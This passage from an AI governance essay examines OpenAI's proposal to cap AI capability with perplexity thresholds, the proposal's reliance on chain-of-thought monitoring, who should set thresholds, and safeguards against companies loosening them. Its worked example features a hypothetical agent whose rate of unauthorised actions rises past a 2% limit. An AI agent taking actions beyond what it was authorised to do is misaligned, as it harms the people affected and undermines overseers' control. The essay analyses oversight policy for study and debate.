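The advantage depends on how clearly the rule states its condition. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an earlier November post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closer to a usable condition. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"). An outside evaluator could check whether such a monitor exists and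 how much misbehaviour it catches. "Confidence" is much harder to check, and it can grow because the evidence has improved or because nothing has gone wrong lately.

The proposal's reference to human abilities is also a problem. If it means what people can do with the help of AI, every better model raises human ability and with it the limit on the next model. This rolling baseline could rise as fast as AI itself. To prevent that, the limit would have to be based on what people can do without AI, or with the tools of a stated year.

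Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This addresses the right danger, but the condition for raising the limit may become harder to meet just when developers most want to raise it. Pachocki expects that AI could bring many rapid advances in training methods as early as 2027, and he doubts that progress in alignment and monitoring will keep up.

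The proposal doesn't specify a number for any limit, a penalty for crossing one or a body that would decide when to raise one. It says that applying the standards will require some judgement. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text that it didn't see in training. If the model gives the correct token *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, then over *N* tokens

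log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

Lower values are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The table converts OpenAI's published values the same way.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
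|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but "transformative" |

Pachocki favors perplexity because it has outlasted other tests. The benchmarks for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. It also doesn't depend on how much of the research AI has done. At METR, Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits, and a colleague writing in a personal capacity considered it a better guide than training compute, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

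The measure has several weaknesses, many of which Pachocki lists himself.

**Perplexity misses much of the progress.** It is measured on the *base model*, the model as it stands after the first stage of training, before later training turns it into a useful assistant. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable but doesn't reduce its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed that increase. It would also encourage developers to put more effort into later training, which it doesn't cover.

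**Log-perplexities from different developers are hard to compare.** Suppose two models predict a 400-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. One developer's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, so their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. A rule that stops models scoring below 0.90 would stop only the first. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests a similar correction. He could already report a comparable value of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to its test data.

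That test data is OpenAI's internal code, which is a sensible choice for OpenAI. But outsiders can't verify the values, and how well a model predicts one company's code may indicate little about its skill in other areas, such as biology. Sharing the data with every developer would allow comparisons but make it more likely that some of it ends up in training, which would lower a model's perplexity without making it more capable.

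**Nobody knows the lowest possible value.** Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model can't reach zero. If the floor is 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error above the floor. If the floor is 0.30, the same move removes about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so drops of the same size don't add the same amount of danger.

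Perplexity values don't correspond to any harm. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. thezvi adds that abilities and perplexity may be correlated partly because everything improves over time. OpenAI gives no human perplexity score, so a perplexity limit would not by itself limit AI "relative to people".

Perplexity therefore seems better suited to an alarm level than to a limit. If a base model's perplexity falls below an agreed value, its developer could be required to test the model fully before training it further, and to show that it can monitor the resulting model. An alarm level can be useful without an exact link between perplexity and harm, and thezvi argues that each developer's own trend would be informative even before the values are comparable between companies. Models could still become dangerous without reaching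 the alarm level, so developers would also need to test finished systems.

### Who should decide

Altman and Brockman leave it to "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts a more practical version of the question in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, to rate 98 statements about thresholds. 166 people took part, although many skipped some questions.

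The experts generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds and governments to be able to enforce them. One reason was that companies have a conflict of interest and may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The experts did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or on how many there should be.

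The survey predates most of the events in this section, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Five of its statements concern how thresholds should change as AI becomes more capable, for instance by becoming more averse to risk, but none covers who may approve a change. The lack of agreement on what justifies a threshold also makes agreement on what justifies moving one unlikely.

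OpenAI has published a procedure for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group, executives and the heads of several departments may propose changes. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes the changes with its reasons within 30 days of the update. It reviews the whole document at least once a year.

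This meets the main requirement in the SaferAI study, a change log with reasons. But everyone in the process works for OpenAI or sits on one of its boards, and the boards receive material updates "for oversight", which doesn't clearly give them a veto. The document doesn't define "material". The 30 days start at the update, so a new threshold can take effect before outsiders know the reason for it. That delay is long enough to matter, because OpenAI rated Astra only two weeks after announcing its rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework*. The procedure covers only this document, so it doesn't settle how OpenAI must handle that rewrite.

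### Making a revision easier to check

Publishing the reasons for moving a threshold is useful, but a company can write a plausible reason for almost any change. Other safeguards give outsiders something to check the stated reason against.

**Conditions stated in advance.** The company with the invented agent could write into its policy that it may raise the 2% limit only in proportion to a proven fall in the harm per unauthorised action. It could then raise the limit because its backups had improved, but not because it had missed a launch date. OpenAI's four conditions for responding to a less careful competitor are a real example, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Nobody can foresee every good reason for a change, so a policy also needs to allow changes for unforeseen reasons, but it should make them harder to make.

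**Old and new results side by side.** When a company changes a threshold, it can publish how its recent models stand under both versions:

| Version of the agent | Unauthorised actions | Under the 2% limit | Under the 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 1.4% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Current | 1.9% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Next, about to launch | 2.4% | Not allowed | Allowed |

Here the revision changes the outcome only for the version that the company wants to launch. That doesn't prove bad faith, because the backups may be as good as the company claims, but readers know what to ask about. This safeguard takes little effort, and it also works for thresholds written in words if the company states its judgement under each wording. OpenAI could do it for Astra as soon as the new framework is out.

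The comparison also gives a workable definition of loosening. A revision counts as a loosening if any existing model would face weaker requirements under the new text. Without such a definition, a company can present replacing a number with an "overall assessment" as a mere clarification.

**A stricter test for loosening.** If one in 1,000 of the agent's unauthorised actions causes real harm, as before, the 2% limit allows 20 harmful events per million tasks. Suppose staff have reviewed 30,000 unauthorised actions since the company added backups and found 20 harmful ones, or one in 1,500. On this estimate, the limit could rise to 3% without causing more harm. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 2,450 to one in 970. That range includes the original one in 1,000, so the backups may not have reduced the rate at all. A company that must show with confidence that harm won't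 increase would have to keep the limit at 2%.

With three times as much data and the same share of harmful actions, the cautious end of the interval would be about one in 1,165, and the limit could rise to 2.3%. If the first review instead suggested one in 800, the company should lower the limit to 1.6% without waiting for more data. Lowering the limit should require less data than raising it because a limit that is too strict for a few months loses the company some sales, while one that is too loose harms other people.

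The stricter test has two drawbacks. With a million tasks a year and 1% of them involving an unauthorised action, the company would see only 10,000 cases a year, so it would have to test the backups directly instead of waiting for enough cases. A developer that knows it will struggle to loosen a threshold may also start with a lenient one. It would have less reason to do so if it could call a strict threshold provisional and state in advance when it will review the threshold and what evidence it will use.

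**Outside approval** addresses the conflict of interest most directly, but it is slow, and outsiders make mistakes too, as the US nuclear regulator did when it relaxed three thresholds in 1999. Approval is also a weak check if the approver sees only what the company chooses to show. A sensible compromise would be to require approval only for loosening a threshold, so that a company can tighten one the same day, and to give the approver the test results behind the change.

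These safeguards can still allow a standard to weaken gradually if they are applied to each revision separately. A change log usually compares each version with the one before, so several small relaxations could each look harmless, just as small changes between successive models can. Developers should also compare every new version with the original policy and show how today's models would have fared under it.
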